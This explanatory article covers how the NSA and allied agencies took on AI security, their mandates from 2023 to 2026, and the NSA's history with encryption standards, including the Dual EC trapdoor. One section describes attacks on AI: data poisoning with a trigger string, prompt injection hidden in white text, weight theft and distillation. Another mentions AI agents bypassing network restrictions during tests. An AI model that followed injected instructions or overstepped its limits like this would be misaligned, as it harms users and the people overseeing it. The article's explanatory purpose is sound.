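# Intelligence and Security Agencies in AI Security: Standards, Threat Analysis and Secrecy

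## The agencies and why they took up AI security

Intelligence and security agencies gather secret information about foreign powers and guard their own state's secrets. Some specialise in signals intelligence, which involves intercepting communications and breaking into electronic systems. Most rich countries also have a national cyber agency, which advises the country on defending its networks and may be part of the signals intelligence agency or separate from it. Since 2023, both kinds of agency have taken up AI security. They publish advice on protecting AI systems, assess how attackers use AI, and in the United States run a classified test of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time.

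AI security means protecting AI systems from attack and protecting everything else from attackers who use AI. Neither is obviously a job for an intelligence agency. Private companies build the leading models, and company and university researchers discovered most of the known ways to fool them. The agencies' case for a role rests on knowledge and abilities that outsiders lack, and much of this is secret.

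### The bodies and their legal position

The largest of these agencies is the US National Security Agency (NSA), which President Truman founded in 1952. It is part of the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The NSA describes its mission as leading the government in cryptology (making and breaking codes), which it says includes signals intelligence, cybersecurity and support for "computer network operations", a term that covers hacking. The United States also has a civilian body that does no spying, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It looks after the networks of civilian federal departments and advises the operators of infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals.

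The NSA's closest partners are the agencies of the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States.

| Country | Who advises on network defence | Where it sits | Main legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CISA, for civilian networks | Department of Homeland Security, apart from signals intelligence | Act of Congress, 2018 |
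| United States | NSA, for national security systems | Is itself the signals intelligence agency | Presidential orders and statute |
| United Kingdom | National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Inside GCHQ | Intelligence Services Act 1994 |
| Australia | Australian Cyber Security Centre | Inside the Australian Signals Directorate | Intelligence Services Act 2001 |
| Canada | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Inside the Communications Security Establishment | Act of Parliament, in force 2019 |
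| New Zealand | National Cyber Security Centre | Inside the Government Communications Security Bureau | Intelligence and Security Act 2017 |

So in four of the five countries the people who publish advice for hospitals and small firms work for the same organisation as the people who break into foreign networks. Only the United States has a separate civilian agency, and even there the NSA does both jobs. (France and Germany keep the two further apart.)

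An agency that must both gather intelligence and protect its own country's systems has a dual mission. Combining the two is useful because staff who get past defences for a living know which ones slow them down. But the two duties can conflict. Suppose an NSA analyst finds a way to make a popular AI assistant reveal its users' documents. Foreign ministries use the assistant, so the flaw is a source of intelligence, but American hospitals use it too. The NSA can tell the maker and lose the source, or keep quiet and leave the hospitals exposed. The maker's own security team doesn't face this choice because it doesn't gather intelligence.

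### What the agencies can share, and what they can order

Governments classify information according to the damage its release would do. In the United States the levels rise from Confidential to Secret to Top Secret, with further compartments for intelligence, and readers need both a security clearance and a work-related need to see the material. Often the fact itself is harmless, but releasing it could reveal how the agency learned it. Officials call this concern protecting sources and methods. Once a target realises which of its machines is leaking information, it fixes the leak and the agency loses access.

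Agencies usually get round this with a tear line. Suppose an agency has broken into a hacking group's mail server and reads there that the group has copied a commercial AI model. The full report identifies the server. An officer then rewrites the finding below a line further down the page, in a form that can be shared with the company: a foreign group has probably copied the model, and the company should look for large transfers out of a certain storage system in March. The company can act on this, but without the underlying evidence it cannot tell whether "probably" is based on an intercepted boast or a file listing.

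A document's weight also depends on its legal status. Most of what the agencies publish about AI is guidance, which nobody has to follow. A technical standard is a specification that a standards body has adopted and that an assessor can use to check a product or an organisation. It becomes compulsory when a law or a contract requires it. A binding directive is an order to a named set of recipients, nearly always other parts of government.

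The NSA's power to give such orders is narrower than its reputation suggests. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), dated 12 June 2026, sets the current terms. It concerns national security systems, roughly the government computers that hold classified information or serve military and intelligence missions. The NSA's director is the "National Manager" for these systems and may send an agency head an emergency directive in response to a serious known or suspected threat, or to intelligence that an adversary has the ability and intent to strike them. A secret report can therefore lead directly to an order. A committee on which the NSA holds one of four seats sets the standing rules, and the White House required the NSA to withdraw its own standing directives once the committee had incorporated the ones worth keeping.

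These orders cover systems that a contractor runs on an agency's behalf, but not the chatbot that the same contractor sells to the public. The NSA therefore has to persuade AI companies to make any changes it wants in their commercial products.

### How an AI system comes under attack

In September 2023, General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, gave a workable definition of AI security. He said it means keeping AI systems from "learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing" (Clark, 2023, *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*). Attackers use different methods to cause each of these three failures.

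In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the large collection of examples a model learns from. Suppose a company trains a malware scanner on files from a public archive. An attacker uploads thousands of malicious files labeled "harmless", each containing the same odd string of characters. The scanner learns to treat files with that string as harmless, so the attacker adds it to all their later malware.

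Prompt injection targets a model that is already trained. A language model receives its instructions and the material it has to process as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. An attacker can send an email with a line of white text on a white background, asking for the last ten invoices to be sent to an outside address. The owner of the mailbox never sees the line, but the AI assistant that summarises the email reads it and may comply.

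Models can also be stolen. A trained model consists of its weights, billions of numbers in a set of files, so anyone who copies the files has the model. An intruder who gets into a developer's storage system for one night can then run the model on other machines, strip out its safeguards and study it for weaknesses without the developer noticing. Distillation, a related and cheaper method, requires no break-in. The copier asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains a second model on the answers. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, FBI and CISA warned that China-based companies were distilling American developers' models on an "industrial scale".

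Finally, AI developers get chips, data sets, software libraries and sometimes whole models from outside suppliers, and a compromised supplier exposes its customers. For example, an attacker might take over the account of the volunteer who maintains a small library for loading model files and add a few lines of code to the next update, creating a back door in every data centre that installs it.

The agencies have more experience with some of these attacks than with others. Stealing files and tampering with suppliers are old computer security problems with a new target, and signals intelligence agencies have carried out and defended against both for decades. They have no particular head start on poisoning and prompt injection, which arise from how models learn and process input.

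### The American mandates, 2023 to 2026

Nakasone gave his definition on 28 September 2023 at the National Press Club in Washington, where he announced that the NSA was setting up an Artificial Intelligence Security Center (AISC). The centre brought together the agency's existing AI security work. According to Clark, its purpose is to develop good practice, evaluation methods and risk frameworks for the national security departments and for the companies that supply the military. AP's *National Security Agency is starting an artificial intelligence security center* (2023) reports that it was placed inside the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which deals with private industry. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2023) reported in *NSA AI Security Center* that an NSA study had already identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security problem.

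At this stage the AISC was an adviser. A year later, on 24 October 2024, President Biden gave it a testing role on paper when he issued the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) highlighted two of the memorandum's instructions on offensive cyber threats. The civilian AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The AISC was to develop the ability to run rapid classified tests of AI models within 120 days, by 21 February 2025, a month into the next administration. This division of labour has lasted, with a civilian body dealing openly with companies and an NSA centre running classified tests.

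That administration kept NSM-25 for another fifteen months. On 5 June 2026 President Trump rescinded it, along with its associated guidance, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) justifies the decision by saying that the Biden document was outdated and had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

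For the AISC the largest change was in what it had to do with companies. NSPM-11 mentions the centre by name once, in a paragraph that gave the NSA and several departments 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop partnerships with "willing" firms to protect the most advanced American AI, including against distillation. The White House listed what the partnerships may involve:

- sharing intelligence about threats
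- joint red-team exercises, in which friendly attackers try to break the system
- help with vetting staff
- security research that companies could not do alone
- better physical and digital protection for data centres
- technical support of the kind that arms manufacturers already get

Staff vetting stands out because the government can sometimes look up whether a job applicant has ties to a foreign intelligence service, which an AI company cannot do.

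The rescission of NSM-25 ended the order for classified testing but did not require the NSA to dismantle whatever it had built. Three days earlier, Trump had set new terms for testing frontier models in Executive Order 14409. NSPM-11 gave the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security use. The methods were to be submitted "at appropriate classification levels" for review before publication "where appropriate", so the drafters plainly expected some to stay secret. In the same 120 days, the two offices and the Pentagon were to write baseline security practices for the national security departments.

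NSPM-11 also dropped the Biden policy's requirement, as summarised by DLA Piper, that agencies monitor and reduce the risks their AI posed to privacy, safety and human rights, and the risk of discrimination. In its place is a general commitment that AI use must respect the Constitution, civil liberties and privacy law, with commanders and agency heads accountable for it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, called this lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The charge is hard to judge from the memorandum alone, because much of the detail was to follow within 90 days, in a new governance policy for national security systems and in a classified annex.

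The centre then changed its name. The NSA published a paper under the AISC's name on 20 May 2026, and NSPM-11 still used "AI Security Center" on 5 June. On 29 September Trump signed an order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". In a press release of 20 October, the NSA (2026) called the centre the Super Intelligence Security Center and CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The NSA's news list for those weeks doesn't include an announcement of the change, so the exact day is uncertain, but the order is very probably the cause. Nothing besides the name need have changed, because the order defines the new term as whatever existing law means by artificial intelligence, according to the full text printed in the Hindustan Times'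 *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

### The reasons they give, and one they stress less

The first stated reason is that the armed forces and intelligence services are putting AI into their own systems, and the NSA, which is responsible for the security of those systems, must therefore understand AI. This is the least disputable reason, and it would justify an AI security office even if no foreign power had ever targeted an American model.

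Another reason is theft, which has concerned the agencies from the start. Nakasone said in 2023 that adversaries had stolen American intellectual property for decades and would try to do the same with AI. The distillation warning of September 2026 was more specific and named both a technique and a country.

A third reason, AI-assisted attack, became prominent later. The founding statements of 2023 were mostly about threats to AI systems. By October 2024 the AISC had been ordered to develop tests relevant to offensive hacking, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Executive Order 14409 as treating AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack. The remit has since widened again, with guidance that the NSA announced in October 2026 on incidents in which AI agents take significant actions their users did not intend,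 such as bypassing network restrictions or breaking into other systems during a test. Such incidents require no outside attacker, and including them goes some way beyond the definition of AI security in NSPM-11, which is about the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems.

The agencies also want to use the models themselves. This aim is public, though it seldom appears in the security guidance. In NSPM-11, the White House ordered that national security staff get the most advanced frontier models "without delay", and told procurement offices to close the gap between what the public and government staff can use. In the months after the memorandum, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said that the agency was talking to developers to get "access to all the models", as ExecutiveGov reported. The same talks were meant to carry out the voluntary testing scheme. In that account,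 access might mean using a model that the company hosts, running it inside a government facility, or using it to test the defences of classified networks. The NSA was also planning a reorganisation, due to begin in October 2026, with a mission centre devoted to AI, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*.

A government can properly want good software, but being a customer complicates its relationship with AI companies. A company deals with the same agency as security adviser, tester and eager customer, and a signals intelligence agency has reason to want early access to a model that is alarmingly good at breaking into networks. NSPM-11 adds some commercial pressure. It bars suppliers from keeping the ability to switch off or materially alter, without government approval, an AI system on which the armed forces depend, and it requires departments to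 end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. The agency and the developer do share an interest in preventing theft, because a customer who relies on a model has good reason to keep it out of foreign hands.

### What the agencies claim to bring

When the AISC issued its first guidance in April 2024, the NSA's cybersecurity director, Dave Luber, said the agency was "uniquely positioned" to offer such advice, MeriTalk reported. His claim combines several smaller ones, some stronger than others.

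The main reason the agencies give is their access to foreign intelligence. MeriTalk's *NSA Launching New AI Security Center* quotes Nakasone as wanting the AISC to be the NSA's focal point for "leveraging foreign intelligence insights", and the NSA has said that it knows adversaries are building and testing tools for use against AI systems. If so, it knows something that developers can only guess from their own logs. Whether outsiders benefit depends on how much of this intelligence remains after the agencies remove sensitive details so they can share it more widely. Even good advice is weak evidence of that benefit if a competent engineer could have written it without the intelligence.

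The second is offensive skill. People who break into defended networks for a living should be better judges of whether an AI model makes that work easier, and should recognise a dangerous result that a less experienced tester would miss. This is plausible, and the fair way to test it is to compare the agency's findings about a model with others' findings about the same model.

There is little doubt that the agencies have access to classified systems. Under NSPM-12, the NSA assesses the defences of national security systems across the government, and only cleared staff can test an AI attack on a realistic copy of a military network. The agencies' cryptographic expertise is equally real but applies to fewer AI security problems. Encryption and digital signatures help protect model weights from theft and show that nobody has altered a model file on its way to the user, but they don't stop an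 assistant from following instructions hidden in white text.

The agencies' remaining advantage is their authority to convene. Rival companies come to the meetings they call, and foreign partners sign their guidance. The AISC issued its first guidance jointly with CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of the other four Five Eyes countries, a group of signatories that no university department could assemble.

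One objection to the agencies' role is that AI developers have most of the relevant knowledge. A developer has the weights, the training records and the logs of millions of users, and it can retrain a model and see what changes, while an agency has only what the developer lets it have. The AISC's first guidance partly supports this objection, since it advises organisations to require a threat model (an account of who might attack the system and how) from the AI system's primary developer. But developers also have a product to sell, so somebody needs to check their reassurances about its safety.

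Academics produce research that others can check. They usually have less access than the companies or the agencies, and they often study older or smaller models. But they publish their methods, so other laboratories can repeat the work and debate can expose mistakes. Only the few people with the necessary clearance can check a classified test, and most of them work for the government or its contractors. If such a test wrongly finds a model harmless, outsiders may not learn of the mistake until an attack exposes it.

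## The NSA and public encryption standards

Both supporters and opponents of NSA involvement in AI security can cite the agency's record on encryption. The NSA has helped shape civilian encryption standards since the 1970s, and because of its dual mission it has also tried throughout that time to read messages encrypted with them. One early cipher it helped shape had a hidden strength and an obvious weakness. About thirty years later, the NSA promoted a random number generator that almost certainly had a back door.

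### The Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. Without encryption, a thief who tapped the line could record an order to pay out money and resend it repeatedly. IBM's team designed a cipher and submitted it to the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, which adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The NSA advised IBM on the design. The government published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for its design, and outsiders soon had doubts about the length of the key and a set of unexplained tables.

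The key is 56 bits long, so there are 2^56 possible keys, or about 72 quadrillion. That was a lot for the computers of 1977 to search, but a government that could afford special hardware could plausibly have tried them all. A Senate committee reported in 1978 that the NSA had persuaded IBM that a shorter key was enough.

DES encrypts 64 bits of a message at a time, in sixteen rounds. Each round mixes half of those bits with part of the key and passes the result through eight lookup tables, called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. The S-boxes do most of the scrambling. Without them, DES would amount to a set of linear equations that an attacker could easily solve. Someone who knew a technique that others didn't could therefore have chosen non-random tables that looked random.

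Around 1990 two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published differential cryptanalysis, a method that let outsiders examine the tables properly. It requires the attacker to choose messages and have them encrypted by a machine that holds the secret key. The attacker sends pairs of messages that differ in a few chosen bits and follows the difference through the sixteen rounds. Following a single message is hopeless because unknown key bits enter at every round.

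This works because DES mixes in the key with an operation called XOR, which compares two strings of bits and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If the two messages arrive at a table as *a* and *b*, and the key bits there are *k*, the difference between the two inputs is

(*a* XOR *k*) XOR (*b* XOR *k*) = *a* XOR *b*

and the key has dropped out. What comes out of the table is less certain, but some outcomes are likelier than others. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, gives an example from the first S-box. There are 32 pairs of inputs that differ by 110100, and for eight of them the outputs differ by 0010. If the table spread its outputs evenly, each of the sixteen possible differences would turn up twice. An attacker who bets on 0010 therefore wins one time in four, and can string bets like this together from round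 to round. When the final outputs show the predicted difference, the bets have probably all come off, and the attacker can work back to some of the key bits.

Don Coppersmith, who had been on the IBM team, explains in his article how the designers made those bets unlikely to succeed. They built the tables so that no difference had odds better than eight in 32, or one in four. They also made differences spread: changing one input bit of a table changes at least two output bits, and the wiring sends each table's four output bits to six tables in the next round. Coppersmith sets out to show that a difference must pass through at least 1.6 tables per round on average. An attacker has to get twelve rounds right, which takes about 19 bets, and even at the best odds the chance of winning them all is (1/4)^19, or roughly one in 275 billion. Biham and Shamir's best attack needed about 1.6 × 10^14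 chosen messages, which is more than a million gigabytes. This is fewer than the 2^56 trials needed to try every key, but an attacker can try keys on their own hardware, whereas the victim's machine has to encrypt the chosen messages.

According to Coppersmith, IBM's designers knew of the method by 1974 and called it the "T attack". They kept quiet about it after talking to the NSA, because explaining the tables would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers. The encyclopedia article *Data Encryption Standard* reports that Walter Tuchman, another of the designers, recalled numbering the team's documents and locking them in safes.

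The NSA's share of the credit is less clear than people often assume. Schneier has written that academics took two decades to see that the agency's "tweaks" had improved DES. But Coppersmith credits the IBM team, and the journalist Steven Levy reports that IBM's researchers discovered the attack themselves. An older copy of *Data Encryption Standard* includes a denial from the IBM side that the NSA had dictated "a single wire". If that is right, the agency's main contribution to the tables was to ask for secrecy about their design. Coppersmith helped design the tables, so he isn't a neutral witness, but readers needn't take his word for their quality because anyone can check the published tables against his criteria. Other researchers had also worked out several of the criteria before he listed them.

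The secrecy around differential cryptanalysis harmed cipher designers who didn't know about it. In the 1980s the Japanese telephone company NTT released a cipher called FEAL. Coppersmith notes that early forms of differential cryptanalysis broke a four-round version in 1988 and that Sean Murphy used the method on a newer version in 1990. NTT's designers were presumably unaware that IBM and the NSA had known about this kind of attack for more than a decade.

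DES eventually became insecure because its key was too short, and people could foresee this without secret knowledge. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described a key-search machine in the mid-1970s. May's *Cyphernomicon*, an internet compendium of the 1990s, mentions an updated design by Michael Wiener that could find a key within days. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours.

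### A random number generator with a trapdoor

Encryption also depends on keys that nobody can guess. Software makes them with a pseudorandom number generator, which turns a small secret, its internal state, into a long sequence of random-looking numbers. An attacker who learns the state can compute later keys without attacking the cipher.

The NSA designed one such generator, Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC). It appeared in a draft American banking standard in June 2004, and the security company RSA made it the default in its BSAFE software library that year, according to Niederhagen's *Dual EC*. ISO, the international standards organisation, adopted it in 2005 and NIST in June 2006, although researchers had already pointed out that its numbers weren't quite random.

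Dual EC uses an elliptic curve, which for this purpose is a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. Adding up *n* copies of a point P gives the point *n*P. A computer can do this quickly even when *n* is 77 digits long, but nobody knows a practical way to go backwards and find *n* from P and *n*P. The standard fixes two points, P and Q. If x(A) means the horizontal coordinate of a point A, each step of the generator runs as follows, starting from a secret state *s*:

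1. Compute *r* = x(*s*P).
2. Output x(*r*Q), leaving off the top 16 bits.
3. Replace the state with x(*r*P).

In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, gave a short talk about the two points at the Crypto conference. Their *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90* notes that the mathematics of the curve guarantees that some number *e* exists for which P = *e*Q. If the designers picked Q at random, nobody knows *e*, and finding it is as hard as breaking the curve. But a designer could also pick *e* first, keep it secret, and compute Q from it, and Q would look just as random. The standard did not explain where Q came from.

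Suppose an attacker does know *e* and sees one output. If the attacker can recover the whole point *r*Q, one multiplication does the rest:

*e*(*r*Q) = *r*(*e*Q) = *r*P

The horizontal coordinate of *r*P is the generator's next internal state, so the attacker can now predict everything that follows.

To get from the output to *r*Q, the attacker must fill in the 16 missing bits. There are only 2^16, or 65,536, possibilities, so a computer can try them all. For each guess, the equation of the curve either gives the vertical coordinate or shows that no such point exists, which rules out about half. When points do exist, there are two mirror-image ones, but both lead to the same next state. The attacker computes the next output from each of the remaining 32,000 or so candidate states and compares it with the real one. On the smallest of the standard's curves, each output is 30 bytes long, and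 two bytes of the following output are enough to cut the candidates to one or two. This is why Project Bullrun's *The basic back door* lists the attack's requirements as the secret number plus 32 bytes of output. Servers routinely send that many random bytes unencrypted when setting up some encrypted connections.

Small changes would have ruled out a backdoor. If the generator had left off half of each 256-bit coordinate, recovering the missing half would have taken 2^128 guesses, which is infeasible. The designers could also have derived Q from a published phrase by a published formula, so that anyone could check that it wasn't built around a secret.

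Shumow and Ferguson did not accuse anyone of planting *e*. Schneier was blunter. *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG* (Schneier on Security, 2007) advised readers not to use the generator under any circumstances. He was also puzzled that anyone would want it, since it was slower than the alternatives in the same standard. Project Bullrun cites slides by John Kelsey of NIST which say that someone had first raised the issue earlier, in a meeting of the banking standards committee. The generator stayed in the standard for another six years after 2007.

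In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about the agency's efforts to weaken commercial encryption, including a programme called Bullrun. For Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, the reports indicated that the generator was part of a systematic NSA effort. The NSA has never published *e* or admitted to having it, so strict proof is missing. But the circumstantial evidence is strong, and some of it concerns changes that would have made the trapdoor easier to use:

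- The 2006 text let software stir extra data into the state, which spoiled the attack. A revision in March 2007 made the attack work again. Project Bullrun's *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007* (2014) offers the theory that NIST had added the extra data without knowing about the back door and that the NSA then talked it into the change.
- A proposed extension to TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, would have made servers reveal more random output. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* finds that the published security reason for this extension was wrong.

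The same researchers caution that the textbook attack is too simple for real TLS software. Products revealed different amounts of output, refreshed their state at different times and sometimes had bugs that interfered with the attack, so how exploitable the back door was depended on the product. An outsider can also take over a back door. In 2015 the network company Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers showed that an intruder had replaced Juniper's Q with a different one. Anyone who knew the number matching the new Q could have read the customers' traffic.

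NIST advised against using Dual EC in September 2013 and removed it from its recommendations in April 2014. That year, outside advisers told NIST that it could consult the NSA but had to be able to assess the agency's advice and reject it where necessary. In 2016 NIST published a new process for cryptographic standards, which committed it to open drafts and public comment.

The DES tables of 1977 and the Q of 2006 were both unexplained numbers that the NSA had some part in, but outside researchers could learn more about the tables than about Q. The secret behind the tables was a method of attack, and once Biham and Shamir had found it for themselves, they could run it against the cipher and see that the tables resisted it. Shumow and Ferguson could prove that Q might conceal a trapdoor, but the key to it would be a secret number, and no further study of the algorithm could show whether anyone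 held that number.

### Simon and Speck

Cryptographers still had Dual EC in mind when the NSA returned to ISO with two more designs. Its researchers had begun work in 2011 on Simon and Speck, two cipher families for sensors, radio tags and other devices with very little computing power. The agency published them in the summer of 2013, and in 2014 the American delegation proposed adding them to ISO's standard for lightweight encryption.

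The NSA attested that it knew of no way for itself or anyone else to exploit either cipher. It had published them without a security analysis or an explanation of the design, which ESMT's *The NSA still gets their way when it comes to cryptographic standards* describes as a breach of mandatory good practice. The agency released a design rationale in 2017, after strong opposition at ISO, but *How we avoided a second Dual EC DRBG fiasco* (Ashur and Luykx, 2018) says that many questions remained open. Tech Monitor reported that one of them was about the choice of matrices in the part of Simon that expands the key. ISO dropped the proposal in April 2018, after three and a half years of argument.

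Nobody had found a back door in Simon or Speck. Neal Ziring, a technical director at the NSA, pointed out that academics around the world had been analysing them since 2014. This was a fair point, because the ciphers were as open to outside testing as DES. But the history of DES, which people usually tell in the NSA's favour, counted against the agency here because it shows the limits of such testing. Academics can report that their own attacks fail, but they cannot rule out a general method that an intelligence agency has kept secret, as the NSA once did for about fifteen years.

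ISO also had less need for Simon and Speck because it already had two lightweight ciphers, PRESENT from the French company Orange and CLEFIA from Sony. Its refusal was only partial, since in November 2018 it published separate standards for using Simon and Speck in the radio link of identification tags, according to the NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*.

### The post-quantum competition and the IETF dispute

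A large quantum computer could break the methods browsers and websites now use to agree on a key. Nobody knows when one will exist, but an eavesdropper can store traffic today and decrypt it once one does. In 2016 NIST invited cryptographers everywhere to propose replacements, publish them with their reasoning and attack one another's entries. The contest ran for six years. In the summer of 2022, weeks after NIST announced its first choices, two researchers in Belgium broke SIKE, a candidate still in the running. Their attack required no security clearance and took about an hour on a single processor core.

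A team of academic and company researchers designed the winning algorithm for agreeing on keys, now called ML-KEM, and NIST made it a standard in August 2024. ML-KEM has no fixed constant like Dual EC's Q in which to hide a trapdoor, because each new key pair comes with a fresh random seed, which a public formula turns into the numbers both sides use.

Some doubts about the process remained even after this. Daniel J. Bernstein, one of the researchers who had traced the history of Dual EC, sued the US government in 2022 for records of the NSA's dealings with NIST. In 2023 he disputed NIST's estimate of the strength of the smallest version of ML-KEM. cr.yp.to's *NSA and IETF, part 9* (2026) lists both episodes in its index of his blog. Bernstein had a personal interest, since he wrote rival entries in the contest and designed the elliptic curve used in the most common hybrid, described below.

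His larger dispute is with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's protocols, including TLS. Most software that uses ML-KEM in TLS runs it alongside an older elliptic-curve method and combines the two results into one key, so an attacker has to break both. *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* (Kwiatkowski and Stebila, 2026) defines three such hybrids, which the IETF put on its standards track. The dispute is over a separate draft, *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026), which lets TLS use ML-KEM alone.

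The NSA's influence here comes from purchasing. Its rules for national security systems (CNSA 2.0) require the largest version of ML-KEM. The NSA and GCHQ have argued against hybrids, partly because combining two methods is more complicated than using one. In an April 2026 complaint on cr.yp.to (2026), Bernstein accused the NSA of trying to buy the IETF's endorsement of weakened cryptography. He had earlier compared the draft to a standard for cars without seatbelts, offered as an option alongside normal cars (cr.yp.to, 2025).

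His side's technical argument is mostly that using an elliptic-curve method alongside ML-KEM insures against a failure of ML-KEM, which is young and may yet prove to have a flaw in its mathematics or software. If it failed, an eavesdropper could immediately read any recorded traffic that ML-KEM alone had protected. Lee (2026) says in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* that the second method adds only 32 bytes and less than a millisecond. The argument tends to pass over the fact that a hybrid helps only against attackers without a large quantum computer, since such a computer can break the elliptic-curve half.

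Supporters of the draft reply that it forces nobody to give up hybrids. Dukhovni (2026), writing in the same email thread as Lee, says the draft is meant to provide a stable description of how to use ML-KEM alone for those who choose to. Several industry bodies, including the mobile-phone standards group 3GPP, wanted such a description to refer to. The IETF also marked the option "N" in its registry, meaning it makes no statement about the method's suitability, and marked the main hybrid "Y" for recommended.

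Buyers may not notice the letter. Tanja Lange, who wrote the Dual EC history with Bernstein and Niederhagen, objected that readers take any published IETF document as an endorsement. When a colleague said that nobody was using the standalone version, Williams (2025) replied in *NSA up to their old tricks* that the NSA can use its purchasing rules to make suppliers adopt it, so present use is a poor guide to future use. That seems right to me of any option that a very large customer requires, whatever the customer's motives.

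Williams also wrote, in a message that Dukhovni quotes, that distrust of the NSA "is not a technical argument". He then conceded that Jacob Appelbaum, a longtime critic of surveillance, had just made one. When two machines agree on a key with ML-KEM, one draws a random value and the other recovers it exactly. The value is 32 bytes long, which is enough for the basic Dual EC attack. If the first machine used a generator like Dual EC, a hostile partner who knew the trapdoor could work out the first machine's later secrets. Dukhovni dismissed this as scaremongering, because ML-KEM already requires a strong random input. The leak is harmless if the generator is sound, and the hybrids have the same leak, so it is a weak reason to prefer them. The editors still added a warning to the draft, citing research on exploiting Dual EC in TLS.

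IETF working groups decide by "rough consensus" rather than by vote. The chairs judge whether it exists, and much of the anger has been about how they made that judgment. *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026) describes the process. A first call for final comments ended in December 2025 without consensus to publish. After a third call, in July 2026, the chairs declared rough consensus and put support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and people with demonstrated expertise. A European Commission official asked how they had counted, and they declined to release any further analysis. Bernstein had repeatedly appealed earlier decisions, but this didn't stop the draft, which was in the queue for publication by November 2026.

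Ivezic, a security consultant, thinks the decision is defensible but the chairs' count is not. He also notes that none of the objectors claims ML-KEM is broken today. Anyone can attack the algorithm and publish the result, which no one could usefully do for Dual EC's Q, but outsiders cannot repeat the chairs' count. They also cannot rule out that the NSA has an undisclosed attack on ML-KEM, and a hybrid makes security depend less on whether it does. After Anthropic published AI-made findings about the algorithm's underlying mathematics on 30 November 2026, the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found the current standards far from compromised but still encouraged hybrids.

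That week the NSA issued new advice on moving to post-quantum encryption. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* reports that the advice pointed to the IETF's hybrids and repeated the requirement for the largest version of ML-KEM. One of the three published hybrids contains that version. The advice is hard to reconcile with the idea that the agency wants to eliminate hybrids, though its purchasing rules still give suppliers a reason to offer ML-KEM alone.

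## Joint public guidance on securing AI

Between April 2024 and May 2026, the NSA and its Five Eyes partners published six documents on protecting AI systems. The NSA's public work on AI security has mostly consisted of written advice like this, whereas in its encryption work it promoted finished designs and expected users to trust numbers whose origin it would not explain. A recommendation such as "give the assistant access to fewer files" cannot hide a trapdoor, and any competent engineer can judge it. It is less clear that the advice had to come from an intelligence agency.

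### From deployment to supply chains

The NSA co-signed British-led guidelines for AI developers in November 2023, before the series began on 15 April 2024 with the NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which is for organisations running AI that others built. In its press release, the NSA (2024) singled out the owners of national security systems and the companies that supply the military. The agencies advised fixing known flaws in AI systems and setting up controls to prevent, detect and respond to attacks.

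The NSA published *AI Data Security* (2025) thirteen months later, for organisations in any industry that train or run AI. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), its three main dangers are that an organisation may acquire data that somebody has already tampered with, that an intruder may alter the data it holds, and that the data may drift. Data drifts when the world changes until the examples a model learned from no longer resemble the data it processes in use. For example, a fraud detector trained before instant payment apps became popular will misjudge many of the payments people make with them. Drift requires no attacker, so the advice already went a little beyond defending against attackers. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026), the recommendations included recording where data came from and signing it digitally, so that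 later changes can be detected.

On 3 December 2025, the NSA joined CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and others in publishing principles for adding AI to operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. The agencies later recommended these principles to operators that need to decide who approves AI in these systems and who is responsible for it.

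Advice on the AI supply chain followed in March 2026, covering the risks from outside suppliers. Two months later, the agencies similarly advised people who build or run AI agents to check that every outside component comes from a trusted source, keep a register of approved components, and consult CISA's advice on software bills of materials, which list everything inside a product.

### Careful adoption of agentic AI services

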